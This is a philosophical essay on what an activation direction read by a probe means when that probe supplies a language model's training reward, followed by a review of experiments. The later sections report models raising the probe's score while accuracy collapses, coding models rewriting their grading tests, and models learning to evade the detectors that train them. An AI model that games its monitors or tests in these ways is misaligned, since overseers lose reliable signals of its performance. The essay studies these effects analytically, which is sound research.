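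R carries information about C if C is more likely when R occurs than when it does not, and there is a common natural reason for this within some region or period. Correlation is therefore necessary for content but not sufficient.

The theory's information condition is easy for the direction to meet. Suppose 40% of claims are true and every true claim has a high activation. If a third of false claims also have high activations, the probability that a claim is true is 2/3 when its activation is high and zero when it is low. If reward training gives 99% of false claims high activations, the first probability falls to about 0.402, but the second is still zero. The activation still carries information about truth in Shea's sense, although it hardly helps anyone pick out true claims. The condition fails only when every claim has a high activation, and the direction then no longer means "this claim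 is true". On Millikan's theory, it could still have that content and be wrong about most claims.

Artiga argues that information this easy to carry can't explain what Shea wants it to explain. The low-frequency calls of fin whales, for example, carry information about the breeding season, the presence of a male, migration and the absence of sea ice. True and false signals of one type also carry the same information, so the information doesn't explain why a particular true signal led to success.

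New signals raise a further objection. Honeybees dance to show other bees the direction and distance of food. Suppose a bee dances for a place that no bee has ever signalled before, and there is no food there. The dance seems to have a false content, but it has never correlated with food at that place. Almost every claim that a language model processes is new in a similar way, and so is almost every exact activation value. The answer in Shea's book is that a correlation can belong to a whole range of states. If activity in the number system rises steadily with the number of items, the level for seven can represent seven even if the learner never met seven items during training.

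Millikan replied that explaining success by truth does not require mentioning natural information, even though simple systems need local, recurring information to work. According to Artiga, she agrees with Shea that mentioning a true representation rules out other causes of success, but denies that the explanation is as thin as Shea suggests. Artiga adds that content depends only on past successes, so it doesn't already include the success we want to explain. Elephants' tusks are adaptations because they helped elephants in the past, whether or not they help now that poachers hunt for ivory. Similarly, a direction's history of marking true claims can help explain a correct answer today, because today's answer is not part of that history.

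This reply seems to answer the charge of circularity, at least for a direction whose content comes from earlier training. But Shea's condition is also useful for identifying the point at which the direction stops carrying information about truth, which a theory based only on past success might not capture.

### Functional content

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) takes both the sender and the receiver of a signal into account. In its model, a sender detects which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The act and the state together determine each one's payoff.

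They distinguish two kinds of content, each a list of numbers that add up to 1. *Informational content* lists the probability of each state given the signal, whether or not the signal benefits anyone. *Functional content* measures how much each state contributes to keeping the sender and receiver using the signal as they do. A signal has functional content only if some selection process holds the system at an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The receiver must also respond to the signal differently from how it responds to at least one other signal.

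The calculation starts with a baseline for each side, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always performs the act that is best for it on average. For each state Sᵢ and signal M, one then takes the amounts by which the sender and the receiver exceed their baselines. If both amounts are positive, the smaller one, dᵢ, measures the interest that they share in that state. The weight of the state is

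xᵢ = P(Sᵢ | M) × dᵢ

and it is zero if either side fails to exceed its baseline. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the functional content. If the receiver sometimes responds to M in one way and sometimes in another, the calculation averages over its responses.

One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals. The payoffs, which are the same for both sides, are:

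| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Without signals, act 3 is best, with an average payoff of 4. In one equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 1. The informational content is (0.5, 0.5, 0). But act 1 earns 7 in state 1 and only 4 in state 2, which is no better than the baseline. The functional content is therefore (1, 0, 0), so the signal means "state 1".

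Functional content also makes false signals possible. In another example, high-quality males always give a costly display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept a displaying male half the time. A displaying male is equally likely to be high or low quality, so the informational content is (0.5, 0.5). Both sides do better than their baselines only when the male is high quality, so the display means "high quality" and is false when a low-quality male gives it.

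### Two receivers

Shea and colleagues consider one receiver. The calculation below extends their definition to two receivers, which they do not propose. The sender is the earlier layers, the receivers are the later layers and the readout, and the signals are "high" and "low". Each receiver gets its own functional content, based on its gains and the sender's.

Suppose that claims are true with probability 0.4. A receiver treats each claim as true or false, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without signals, it does best by treating every claim as false, so its baseline average payoff is 0.6.

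In an honest system, the sender signals "high" for true claims and "low" for false ones. Suppose at first that the sender earns the average of the two receivers' payoffs, so no one can gain by changing strategy. On a true claim, the sender and each receiver earn 1, which is 0.4 above the baseline. For both receivers, the weights for "high" are therefore 1 × 0.4 on true and 0 on false, since "high" never occurs with a false claim. This gives "high" the content (1, 0), or "true".

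Now suppose the sender receives 1 whenever the readout treats a claim as true, and 0 otherwise. The sender's baseline is 0, because a readout that ignored the signal would treat every claim as false. The sender signals "high" for all true claims, which are 40% of all claims, and for a third of the false ones, which are another 20%. Two-thirds of the "high" signals therefore go with true claims.

| When the signal is "high" | True claim | False claim |
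|---|---|---|
| Probability (informational content) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Readout's payoff minus its baseline | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Sender's payoff minus its baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Shared gain | 0.4 | None |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0 |
| Result after normalising | 1 | 0 |

The informational content is (2/3, 1/3), but only true claims leave the readout above its baseline. The calculation would again give the content "true", so any "high" signal sent for a false claim would be false.

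However, the definition doesn't allow this result because the system is not at an equilibrium. The sender earns 0.6 on average and could earn 1 by signalling "high" for every claim. In the mating example, the burden of displaying and the females' frequent refusals stop low-quality males from displaying all the time. A frozen readout can't start rejecting signals, so nothing comparable stops the sender from always signalling "high".

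If the sender does signal "high" to the readout for every claim, the probability of truth given "high" is 0.4, the same as without the signal, so the signal gives the readout no information. The readout is right 40% of the time if it follows the signal, but would be right 60% of the time if it ignored the signal and treated every claim as false. So this isn't an equilibrium either. A readout that could adapt would treat every claim as false, and "high" would have no functional content because the readout would respond to both signals in the same way.

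The equilibrium requirement matters because functional content is supposed to explain why both sides keep using a signal as they do. A frozen readout keeps using the signal in the same way only because the developers fixed its weights.

Adaptation changes the result. Suppose the developers keep refitting the readout, and each "high" signal for a false claim reduces the sender's payoff by 0.8, perhaps through a penalty for errors that they find later. In one equilibrium, the sender signals "high" for all true claims and two-thirds of false ones, and the readout treats "high" as true 80% of the time. The sender's average net payoff from signaling "high" for a false claim is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Half of the "high" signals go with true claims, so the readout does equally well however it responds to them. Its average payoff is 0.8 when "high" goes with a true claim, which is above its baseline,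 but only 0.2 when "high" goes with a false one. "High" therefore means "true", although half of the claims it marks are false.

If the later layers read the same activation as the readout, they can also make honest signalling the sender's best strategy. Let a fraction λ of the sender's payoff depend on whether the readout treats a claim as true, and the rest on whether the later layers respond correctly. When the claim is false and both receivers follow the signal, the sender gets λ for "high" and 1 − λ for "low". If λ is below 0.5, the sender does best by signalling honestly, and "high" means "true" for both receivers even though the readout is frozen. One could still object that no selection process maintains the readout's response to the signal. If λ is above 0.5, the sender does best by always signalling "high", and the later layers do best by ignoring the direction.

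The sender can avoid this trade-off if there is a component that the later layers don't read. It can then signal honestly along the component they do read and raise the score along the other. The component they read still means "true" to the later layers, but the readout's score carries no information about truth.

It would be hard to use functional content to support the reading "this output earns reward", because Shea and colleagues' model assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the signal. With live activations, earning reward is a consequence of the signal, so the sender couldn't detect it beforehand.

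The measure can also yield no shared content. In one of Shea and colleagues' examples, the sender gains from a signal only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2, so the signal has a separate content for each side but none in common. They consider treating "state 1 or state 2" as a single state, which would restore a shared content, but they have no rule that allows this without also turning every vague signal into a perfect one. Choosing "true or approved" as the content of the lawyers' readout faces the same difficulty.

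### Content away from equilibrium

Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* defines the content of a signal as the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the system's present condition. At a *separating equilibrium*, each state of the world has its own signal. The definition applies even when the system is not at an equilibrium. If the present game has no separating equilibrium, one looks for the smallest change to its payoffs that would create one.

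Birch illustrates this with a game in which a sender, who is either needy or healthy, can ask for water. At one equilibrium, needy senders always ask and healthy senders sometimes do. At the nearest separating equilibrium, only needy senders would ask, so the request means "I am needy" and a healthy sender's request is false. The same game is awkward for Shea and colleagues' definition of functional content. At some separating equilibria, both sides do worse than they would without signals, so the signals have no functional content under that definition, even though they distinguish needy senders from healthy ones perfectly.

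When the earlier layers signal "high" for a third of false claims, "high" means "true" on Birch's definition, though that is not its functional content. The sender would have to change 20% of the signals to make the system honest, but 80% to reach the reverse system, in which "high" goes only with false claims. A large enough penalty for "high" on false claims would make the honest system an equilibrium. On this reading, a third of the "high" signals are false.

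The definition is less clear when every claim gets a "high" signal. Reaching the honest system would then require changing the signals for the 60% of claims that are false, while reaching the reverse system would require changing only the signals for the 40% that are true. By that measure the reverse system is nearer, so "high" means "false". But the reverse system would also require the readout to reverse its response, so the honest system is nearer if changes to receivers count too. Birch recognises that measures of distance can disagree and suggests that the content may then be indeterminate.

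A deeper difficulty is how to divide the world into states. If a vervet gives the same call for leopards and cheetahs, the call is a mixed signal when they count as separate states, but a perfect one when "large cat" is a single state. Birch calls this the partition problem and has no solution to it. Shea and colleagues' calculation also starts from a list of states, and neither definition determines which division is right. For the truth direction, "high" can mean "true" if claims are divided into true and false, but not if they are divided into formal and informal.

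## Where the views give different verdicts

Two views can give a direction different contents and still agree about which activations are correct. Whether they disagree about correctness depends on how reward training changes the hidden state. Four outcomes, based on the earlier worked example, show this. In that example, the later layers treat a claim as true when h₁ is above 0.5, and the readout treats it as true when 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is above 0.3. Before reward training, the hidden state is (1, 0) for "Canberra is the capital" and (0, 0) for "Sydney is the capital".

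- Both users keep tracking truth. The hidden states stay the same, and the model names Canberra more often.
- Only the score rises. Training raises h₂ to 0.5 for every claim. Sydney now scores 0.4, so the readout counts it as true, but the later layers still make the model hedge.
- The later layers' use follows the reward. Training raises h₁ to 1 for Sydney. At first, the model asserts the claim because the later layers respond to h₁ as they always have. Eventually they use h₁ to pick out claims that score highly, whether or not those claims are true.
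- The later layers acquire a new use. In this case h₂ starts out as 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, as a by-product of other training, and no later layer reads it. During reward training, the later layers begin to use h₂ to decide whether the model hedges.

The table extends general theories to cases their proponents did not discuss. In the middle two columns, "error" and "correct" describe the high score for Sydney.

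| View | Both track truth | Only the score rises | Use follows the reward | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers fix the content | "True" | Same meaning, no error, because they don't read h₂ | Error at first, then a changed meaning | None before, a new meaning after |
| Readout fixes it (reward reading) | "Earns reward" | "Earns reward", correct | "Earns reward", correct | "Earns reward" throughout reward training |
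| Readout fixes it (purpose reading) | "True" | Same meaning, error | Same meaning, error | "True" before and after |
| Each user has its own content | "True" for both | Error for the readout only | Two meanings, once the later layers' use has changed | One user's meaning before, two users' after |
| Producer fixes it | "True", if the producer responds to truth | Same meaning in h₁, none in h₂ | Changes with what the producer has the function of responding to | None before, possibly one after |
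| Functional content | "True", if the system is at equilibrium | "True" for the later layers, none for the readout | None until the use settles | None for the later layers before, possibly one after |
| No content when users conflict | "True" | None for the score as a whole | None during the change, possibly one after | None if the new use conflicts with the readout's |

### Same verdicts, different contents

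If both consumers track truth, every high activation accompanies a true claim, and every such claim earns reward. The reward reading gives the direction a different content from the other views, but in this case it classifies every activation the same way, so no list of correct and incorrect activations could favour one view.

Shea discusses a similar problem in rats. A neuron fires when a rat is at a certain place in a maze, where there happens to be a little black dot on the floor. Being at that place directly explains why the rat's route led to food. The dot explains it only if we add that the dot makes it likely that the rat is at that place. Shea concludes that the neuron represents the place.

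By this test, truth directly explains why the model's assertions are accurate. But it explains the reward only if we add that true claims have high activations, and in that respect it is like the dot. The views therefore disagree about which success to explain, even when they agree about every activation.

### Opposite treatment of the same claim

The verdicts differ most when only the score rises, because the readout then counts the Sydney claim as true while the later layers make the model hedge. If the later layers fix the content, h₁ is correctly low and the increase in h₂ represents nothing. The score of 0.4 is a mistake on the purpose reading but correct on the reward reading. The score has no functional content for the readout, which now responds to every claim the same way.

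These differences affect whether the network deceives the readout. Shea and colleagues define deception as sending a signal with false content that leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Withholding information isn't enough. On the purpose reading, the high score for Sydney could meet this definition if raising the reward counts as a benefit and defeating the readout's purpose counts as a harm. If the score has no content, it can't be deceptive, even if it misleads the developers.

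### When a meaning changes

If the later layers' use of the direction changes to follow the reward, the views also disagree about when the high h₁ for Sydney is an error. On the view that the later layers fix the content, it is an error at first but may be correct under a new meaning after many more updates.

Suppose 40% of claims are true, and 95 of the last 100 updates that strengthened the later layers' response to h₁ involved true claims. Then truth probably helps explain why the response persists. If only 40 of those updates involved true claims, truth made no apparent difference. But a count of 60 or 70 doesn't determine whether the meaning has changed, and the answer also depends on how many past updates one includes.

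On a theory based on original selection, the direction's meaning never changes, while on Schwartz's account the direction keeps its old function only as long as tracking truth remains useful. *Teleosemantics, selection and novel contents* (2019) develops the idea that learning can let animals represent things their ancestors never met. Reward training could likewise give an old direction new content, though there may be no exact moment when the change happens.

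### Whether there was content before use

The views can disagree about whether h₂ meant anything before the later layers read it. It already carried information about truth, but if the later layers fix its content, it had none then because they weren't using it. On readout-based views, it could already have content because the readout was using it.

*Representation and unexploited content* argues that a representation can have content that its system can't yet exploit, and that teleosemantics fails to allow for this. On this view, h₂ already meant "this claim is true" before the later layers learned to use it. This fits how we talk about learning to read a map that was accurate all along.

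A defender of consumer-based theories can reply that the information in h₂ is enough to explain how the later layers learned to use it. Until they learned to, a high h₂ for a false claim would have made no difference to what the model wrote. This reply seems strong if h₂ was a by-product that no process had yet selected for tracking truth. It is weaker if the readout was already rewarding h₂, because a high value for a false claim could then affect training.

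Even theories based on function may differ on when the new content begins. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* describes philosophers who hold that representations depend on functions but deny that functions depend on past selection. They can attribute content to an accidental double of a person, which the standard theory cannot. An ahistorical theory could likewise attribute content to h₂ as soon as the later layers can use it successfully, whereas a historical theory would do so only after that success had helped to preserve the use.

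If the later layers learn to read h₂ because doing so raises the score, its first content for them may concern reward more than truth.

### What measurements would show

Four kinds of test can help to identify the outcomes. The table gives the results one would expect in the made-up example.

| Test | Both track truth | Only the score rises | Use follows the reward | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
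| Steer along h₁ and h₂ separately | h₁ changes hedging, h₂ doesn't | Same as before training, but h₂ changes the score | h₁ affects the text, perhaps in a new way | h₂ affects the text only after training |
| Fit a fresh probe for truth | Agrees with the old readout | Succeeds where the old readout fails | May find truth elsewhere or not at all | Succeeds before and after |
| Vary claims to test the producer | Responds to truth | Truth affects h₁ but not h₂ | h₁ responds to whatever raises the score | h₂ responds to truth before, perhaps to reward after |
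| Continue training without the reward | Little change | h₂ may shrink without affecting the text | Use may return to truth | Use may last if it improves accuracy |

Steering tests whether later processing responds to an internal difference. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) calls this causal sensitivity and borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. The colours might match some pattern in the world, but they don't represent it because nothing in the brain responds to them. The same reasoning applies to h₂ as long as the later layers ignore it.

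Researchers need to steer along the read and unread components separately, because steering along the readout's whole vector changes both. They also need to compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length, as in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), since any large enough change can disrupt a network. A clear effect shows that the later layers respond to the component, but not whether it means "true" or "earns reward", because either meaning could explain why raising h₁ makes the model assert a claim.

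The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, suggest that information about correctness occupies many dimensions and that a probe's direction captures only one of them. The later layers could then use the information without responding much to that direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy steered along the same direction before and after reward training and found a small apparent effect only afterwards, as one would expect if training had led to a new use of the direction.

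Researchers can use a fresh probe to distinguish a loss of information from a failure of the old readout, as in the earlier worked example. They can also compare the directions of the old and new probes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.99 between concept directions extracted before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the directions hardly moved, but the later layers may still have changed how they use them.

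Accuracy alone can mislead when training changes how often the model makes true claims. *When Does Reward Teach State?* corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

The majority rate is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Suppose a probe is right 92% of the time both before and after training. If 60% of the model's claims were true before training, the probe's recovery was (92 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 80%. If 90% are true afterwards, its recovery is only (92 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 20%. Testing the model before and after training on the same fixed set of claims avoids much of this problem, though it misses changes that affect only the claims the trained model tends to make.

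Researchers can test the producer by varying a claim's truth, wording and expected score independently. Williams points out that "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so claims about capitals can separate truth from common word pairings. The results show what the producer responds to now, but not which response it has the function of giving.

Developers can test whether the new use depends on continued reward by removing that reward and training further. Suppose they reward only correct answers and h₁ soon tracks truth again. This would show that rewarding accuracy can restore the old use, but not that the old meaning survived in the meantime. If the new use persists, it may be helping the model, or the updates may not affect the weights responsible for it. Training a second copy with the old reward would help separate the effect of removing the reward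 from the effect of further training.

This test has another problem under theories that base content on history. Further training adds to that history, so it could create the meaning researchers hoped to detect. A copy of the network saved before the test preserves the weights, but the copy's content is still in dispute.

### Disagreements that measurements leave open

Measurements could settle whether the later layers respond to h₂, whether the hidden state still carries information about truth, and what makes the activation rise. Training records and repeated runs with different rewards could also show how much accuracy contributed to preserving a response. Each result could refute a view's claim about a particular network. For example, the claim that the later layers use h₂ to detect truth is false if those layers don't respond to h₂.

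Even complete records wouldn't settle whether a consumer must have developed in cooperation with the producer, whether recent selection matters more than older selection, or whether content depends on what causes a state or on what makes its use succeed. To answer these questions, one has to say what a theory of content should explain.

Williams's proposal for testing rival contents shows how the choice of consumer affects an experiment. Researchers would change a network's internal states to match the facts more closely in one run and patterns in text more closely in another. Whichever change improved performance more would show which match the network relies on. Williams measures performance by the probability of the model's answers if it was trained only to predict text, and by whether the answers are appropriate and true if it was trained on human preferences.

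A similar experiment could set h₁ to match either the truth or the readout's verdict. On false claims that score highly, matching the truth should make the model more accurate, and matching the verdict should preserve its reward. Measuring both effects doesn't determine which one counts as success. Williams's appeal to training history helps when that history favours one kind of success, but in the running example, earlier training favoured accuracy and later training favoured high scores.

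### Whether anything is left to decide

Someone might reply that nothing is left to decide once we know all these causal facts. Egan defends a general view of this kind in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. On this view, a theory describes the causes of behaviour, and calling a state a representation adds a "gloss" that is useful for some purpose. Egan says a theorist may interpret a frog's state as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

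On this view, developers could say the direction means "earns reward" when they want to predict the effect of further training, and "true" when they want to explain a wrong answer. Developers who chose different meanings wouldn't be disagreeing about a further fact. This accounts well for disputes that remain after every measurement has been made.

Shea answers that reliable correlations can explain how a system produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, gives the example of toads that snap at pellets and bits of cardboard because, on Artiga's account, an internal state falsely represents a fly. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) also argues, against Egan, that content is genuinely explanatory in parts of neuroscience.

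In the running example, the causal account of both assertions is that h₁ was above 0.5 and the later layers made the model assert the claim. If h₁ means "true", we can add that the Canberra assertion succeeded and the Sydney one failed. We can also say that the failure occurred in the earlier layers, which wrote the wrong value. The later layers responded properly to that value, so repairing them would be a mistake.

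Egan accepts that content lets us distinguish accurate states from mistaken ones, but holds that this distinction depends on the purpose of the gloss. Shea answers that causal facts about what stabilised a behaviour determine which outcomes count as successes. This works well for the rat, whose route persisted because it led to food, and for the direction if earlier training selected it for accuracy and no readout has yet affected it. But once training has stabilised some responses because they were accurate and others because they scored highly, the causal facts supply two standards of success, and the high activation for Sydney meets only the standard of scoring highly.

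## What happened in models trained on such rewards

Researchers have trained several real models on signals computed from hidden states, but no study included all the tests needed to distinguish the four outcomes. Most studies checked whether a probe still worked after training, but few checked whether the later layers used what the probe read, so most results only partly match an outcome.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

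The experiment closest to the running example is the student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check every answer.

They trained the model for 100 updates with that program supplying the reward. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct. The probe read the hidden state at the marker that closes the model's written reasoning, just before the answer. Its AUROC was about 0.98, meaning it scored a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one about 98% of the time. Before the updates, the same kind of probe had reached about 0.91.

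The model often gave several answers in one attempt, and in 490 attempts the first answer was right and the last was wrong. A probe fitted at the start of each answer averaged 0.86 for the first answer and 0.15 for the last, so the hidden state tracked the answer the model was about to write. Up to this point, correctness had determined the reward, and the hidden state carried plenty of information about correctness.

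Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the first probe's estimate as the only reward, but kept recording the checking program's score.

| Update | Probe's average score | Checking program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 |

The program gives 0.1 to a wrong answer it can parse, so its average score slightly overstates accuracy. On a separate set of problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from the model before any reinforcement learning, the probe score also reached 0.99 and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

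In Yeung and Ramaswamy's setup, the probe read a copy of the model that was reloaded each round from the latest checkpoint, and its score entered an ordinary policy gradient as a plain number. This is close to the stopped-gradient setup, so training pushed the score up only through the texts that the model wrote. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the model as having "gradient access" to the probe, but they did not differentiate the reward through it.

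The texts did change. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of style in each attempt, such as numbered steps and the phrase "step by step". In the model trained on correct answers, 15% of attempts had at least three of these features. The number of features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness in that model, which probably explains why the probe responded to style at all. In the second probe-trained run, every attempt had at least three features, and the correlation was 0.03. A typical answer from that run used 62, 58, 89 and 68 once each, as the rules require, but came to 84 when the target was 25. The other probe-trained run reached the same score by giving many answers in one attempt instead.

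Of the four outcomes, the closest match is the one in which only the score rises. With an average score of 0.991 and about 24% of answers correct, the wrong attempts must have averaged at least 0.988, even if every correct one scored 1. A readout with its old threshold would therefore have passed nearly all of the wrong attempts. The match is imperfect because the score rose here through changes in the text, and the answers got much worse. In the made-up example, training changes only a component that the later layers ignore, so the answers stay as good as before. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not report fitting a new probe after this training, so it is unclear whether the hidden state kept its information about correctness.

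This is a real case similar to the earlier example of formally worded claims. The high scores for wrong sums are errors on the purpose reading, but they may be correct on a producer-based theory if the earlier layers were always responding to orderly prose. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting probes to examples that separate correctness from style, but they did not try this.

### Did the direction acquire a new use?

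Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that reward training gave the direction a causal role it had lacked, which would make this a real case of a new use. They took 97 partly finished attempts, added a vector to the hidden state at the closing marker, let the model continue, and measured how often it was right. They compared a vector along the probe's direction with one of the same length along a random direction. A strength of 1.0 means the vector was as long as an average hidden state. The table shows the accuracy with the probe's direction minus the accuracy with the random one.

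| Strength | Probe direction, before probe reward | Probe direction, after probe reward | Control direction, after probe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.072 | +0.041 | −0.016 |
| 1.0 | +0.021 | +0.083 | −0.015 |
| 2.0 | −0.031 | −0.052 | 0.000 |

The control direction came from another correctness probe, which read different positions in the text, and was almost at right angles to the rewarded direction. The claim rests on the +0.083 difference in the middle of the table, where accuracy was 0.253 after a push along the probe's direction and 0.170 after a push along a random direction.

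A short calculation shows how much weight that number can bear. If an accuracy *p* comes from *n* independent attempts, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two accuracies, the squared errors add:

√(0.253 × 0.747/97 + 0.170 × 0.830/97) ≈ 0.058

The difference of 0.083 is thus about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to +0.20. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/194, which suggests that each unfinished attempt was continued twice. If the two continuations were independent, the standard error would fall to about 0.04 and the result would be borderline significant. However, this result is for the most favourable of three strengths, and the difference is negative at twice that strength.

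The claim is also about a change, from +0.021 before training to +0.083 after it. That is a rise of 0.062, with a standard error of about 0.09 at 97 attempts. The contrast with the control direction is also uncertain, at 0.098 with an error of about 0.085. Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that +0.083 lies outside the range of −0.07 to +0.02 that they found before training, but that range comes from only three measurements, each with an error of about 0.07.

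The random directions give the clearest sign of noise. At strength 1.0 in the same trained model, accuracy after a random push was 0.170 in one experiment and 0.258 in the other. That gap of 0.088 is larger than the +0.083 effect that the claim depends on. The probe's direction hardly improved on the 0.237 accuracy without a push, so most of the effect comes from the random direction lowering accuracy.

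The experiment therefore can't establish or rule out a new use. Reducing the error to 0.03 would take about 370 independent attempts per condition. The finding before training is also weak, because with so few attempts, a direction that the later layers used moderately could appear unused.

### Mixing the score with other evidence

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried gentler uses of the same probe. In one run, they multiplied its score by the checking program's score, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. In another, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores were used to update the weights. The program still supplied the reward. Accuracy on first answers was 61.1% in the first run and 59.8% in the second, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training. Neither gain is significant when counting one attempt per problem, but neither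 run collapsed.

These runs look most like the outcome in which both users keep tracking truth. Correctness still decided most of the reward, so truth partly explains which weights training kept. But among correct answers, the multiplied reward also favours those with a higher score, and there are no reported results for the probe or the steering experiment in these models.

*From Rebound to Remedy* uses a hidden-state score as a penalty. Its models wrote code and could rewrite the tests that graded it. The researchers found a "shortcut" direction by comparing sentences about gaming a measure with sentences about doing the job properly. When an attempt's score was *z* standard deviations above its group's average, they multiplied its reward by 1 − 2σ(*z*), where σ is the sigmoid function. At *z* = 1 this factor is −0.46, which turns the full reward of 3.5 into a penalty of about 1.6.

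After training with this penalty, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 24.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% without it. It solved 12.0% of test problems honestly, up from 1.2%. A penalty from a separate language model that was asked whether an attempt looked like cheating reduced test rewriting to 31.6%, so reading the hidden state helped only somewhat more. This result can't be matched to an outcome, because the nearly unchanged directions in the same paper come from models trained without the penalty, and the paper reports no such measurement for models trained with it.

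### Rewards read from a frozen copy

In the largest success so far, Prasad and colleagues at the company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model about 24 times the size of the one in the Countdown project, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. One pair of probes locates the claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. In a separate context, the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. A second pair of probes scores the retraction or correction, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, provided the labels for fitting the probes.

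The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It sampled 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help pick one. The 58% has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help.
- 35 points came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the claims that followed more accurate.
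- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Only the first part measures a change in the model on its own. Prasad and colleagues report in their summary for Goodfire that the original model, without any reward training, already made 24.9% fewer false claims through the second route when it had the same monitoring. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the improvement did not come from saying less. The same Gemini pipeline labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so an error in it could affect both, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

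The reward probes read the original model's activations, so only the student's internal consumers used its hidden state during training. This is the most important detail for the question of content. The probes also combined hidden states from many positions, so they did not read a single fixed direction.

After training, Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the student model. Choosing the best of 32 corrections worked equally well whether the probes read the student or the original model. This suggests that the probes still ranked candidates in much the same order, though the comparison used one training run and would not detect a shift that raised every score equally.

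The probes that flag false claims also worked on the trained model. When the system kept corrections out of the running answer, 88% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 61% of all false claims. When the system inserted corrections, the figures were 85% and 56%. These probes never supplied a reward, so training was less likely to degrade them.

The result is closest to the outcome in which both consumers keep tracking truth. The student model became more accurate, and probes for truth kept working. But the researchers did not report steering the student along the probes' directions or similar ones, so we lack evidence that its later layers use what the probes read.

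In both this project and the Countdown project, the reward acted only through text, but the results were opposite. Several differences could explain this. Goodfire's copy was frozen, while the Countdown copy was reloaded each round. Goodfire also rewarded legibility and relevance, set a narrower task, and used a larger model. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. Models can learn to stop triggering a detector that supplies their training signal, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might cause this even with a frozen copy.

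### Which training kept toxicity readable

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using a probe on Gemma-3-1B. They asked the model to respond to toxic online comments and fitted linear probes to predict whether its response was toxic, using labels from a separate text classifier.

In the first method, the original model wrote five responses to each comment. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to prefer the response the probe scored least toxic to the one it scored most toxic. The probe read only the original model, before training began. In the second method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged hidden states that the probe scored as toxic. The gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations during training.

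Wehner and Fritz tested probes that had played no part in training, and fitted new ones afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
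| Imitation, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to about 23% of the comments. DPO lowered this rate however the preference pairs were picked, but a probe could still read toxicity better in the trained model when a probe had picked the pairs than when a classifier had. Refitting the probe did not restore the readability lost with the classifier's pairs.

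Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing preferred responses by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. This explanation is incomplete because, in every DPO run, the model learned only from pairs of texts, without any information about hidden states. The probe could affect the result only through which texts it picked, so the explanation has to lie in how those texts differed. The results may also be due to chance, since each comes from one run and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is only four responses.

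In the runs where a probe picked the pairs, the model's behaviour improved and the concept of toxicity stayed readable. This resembles the outcome in which both users keep tracking the concept, except that the concept here is toxicity instead of truth. As with Goodfire's model, no steering experiment tested whether the later layers used the concept.

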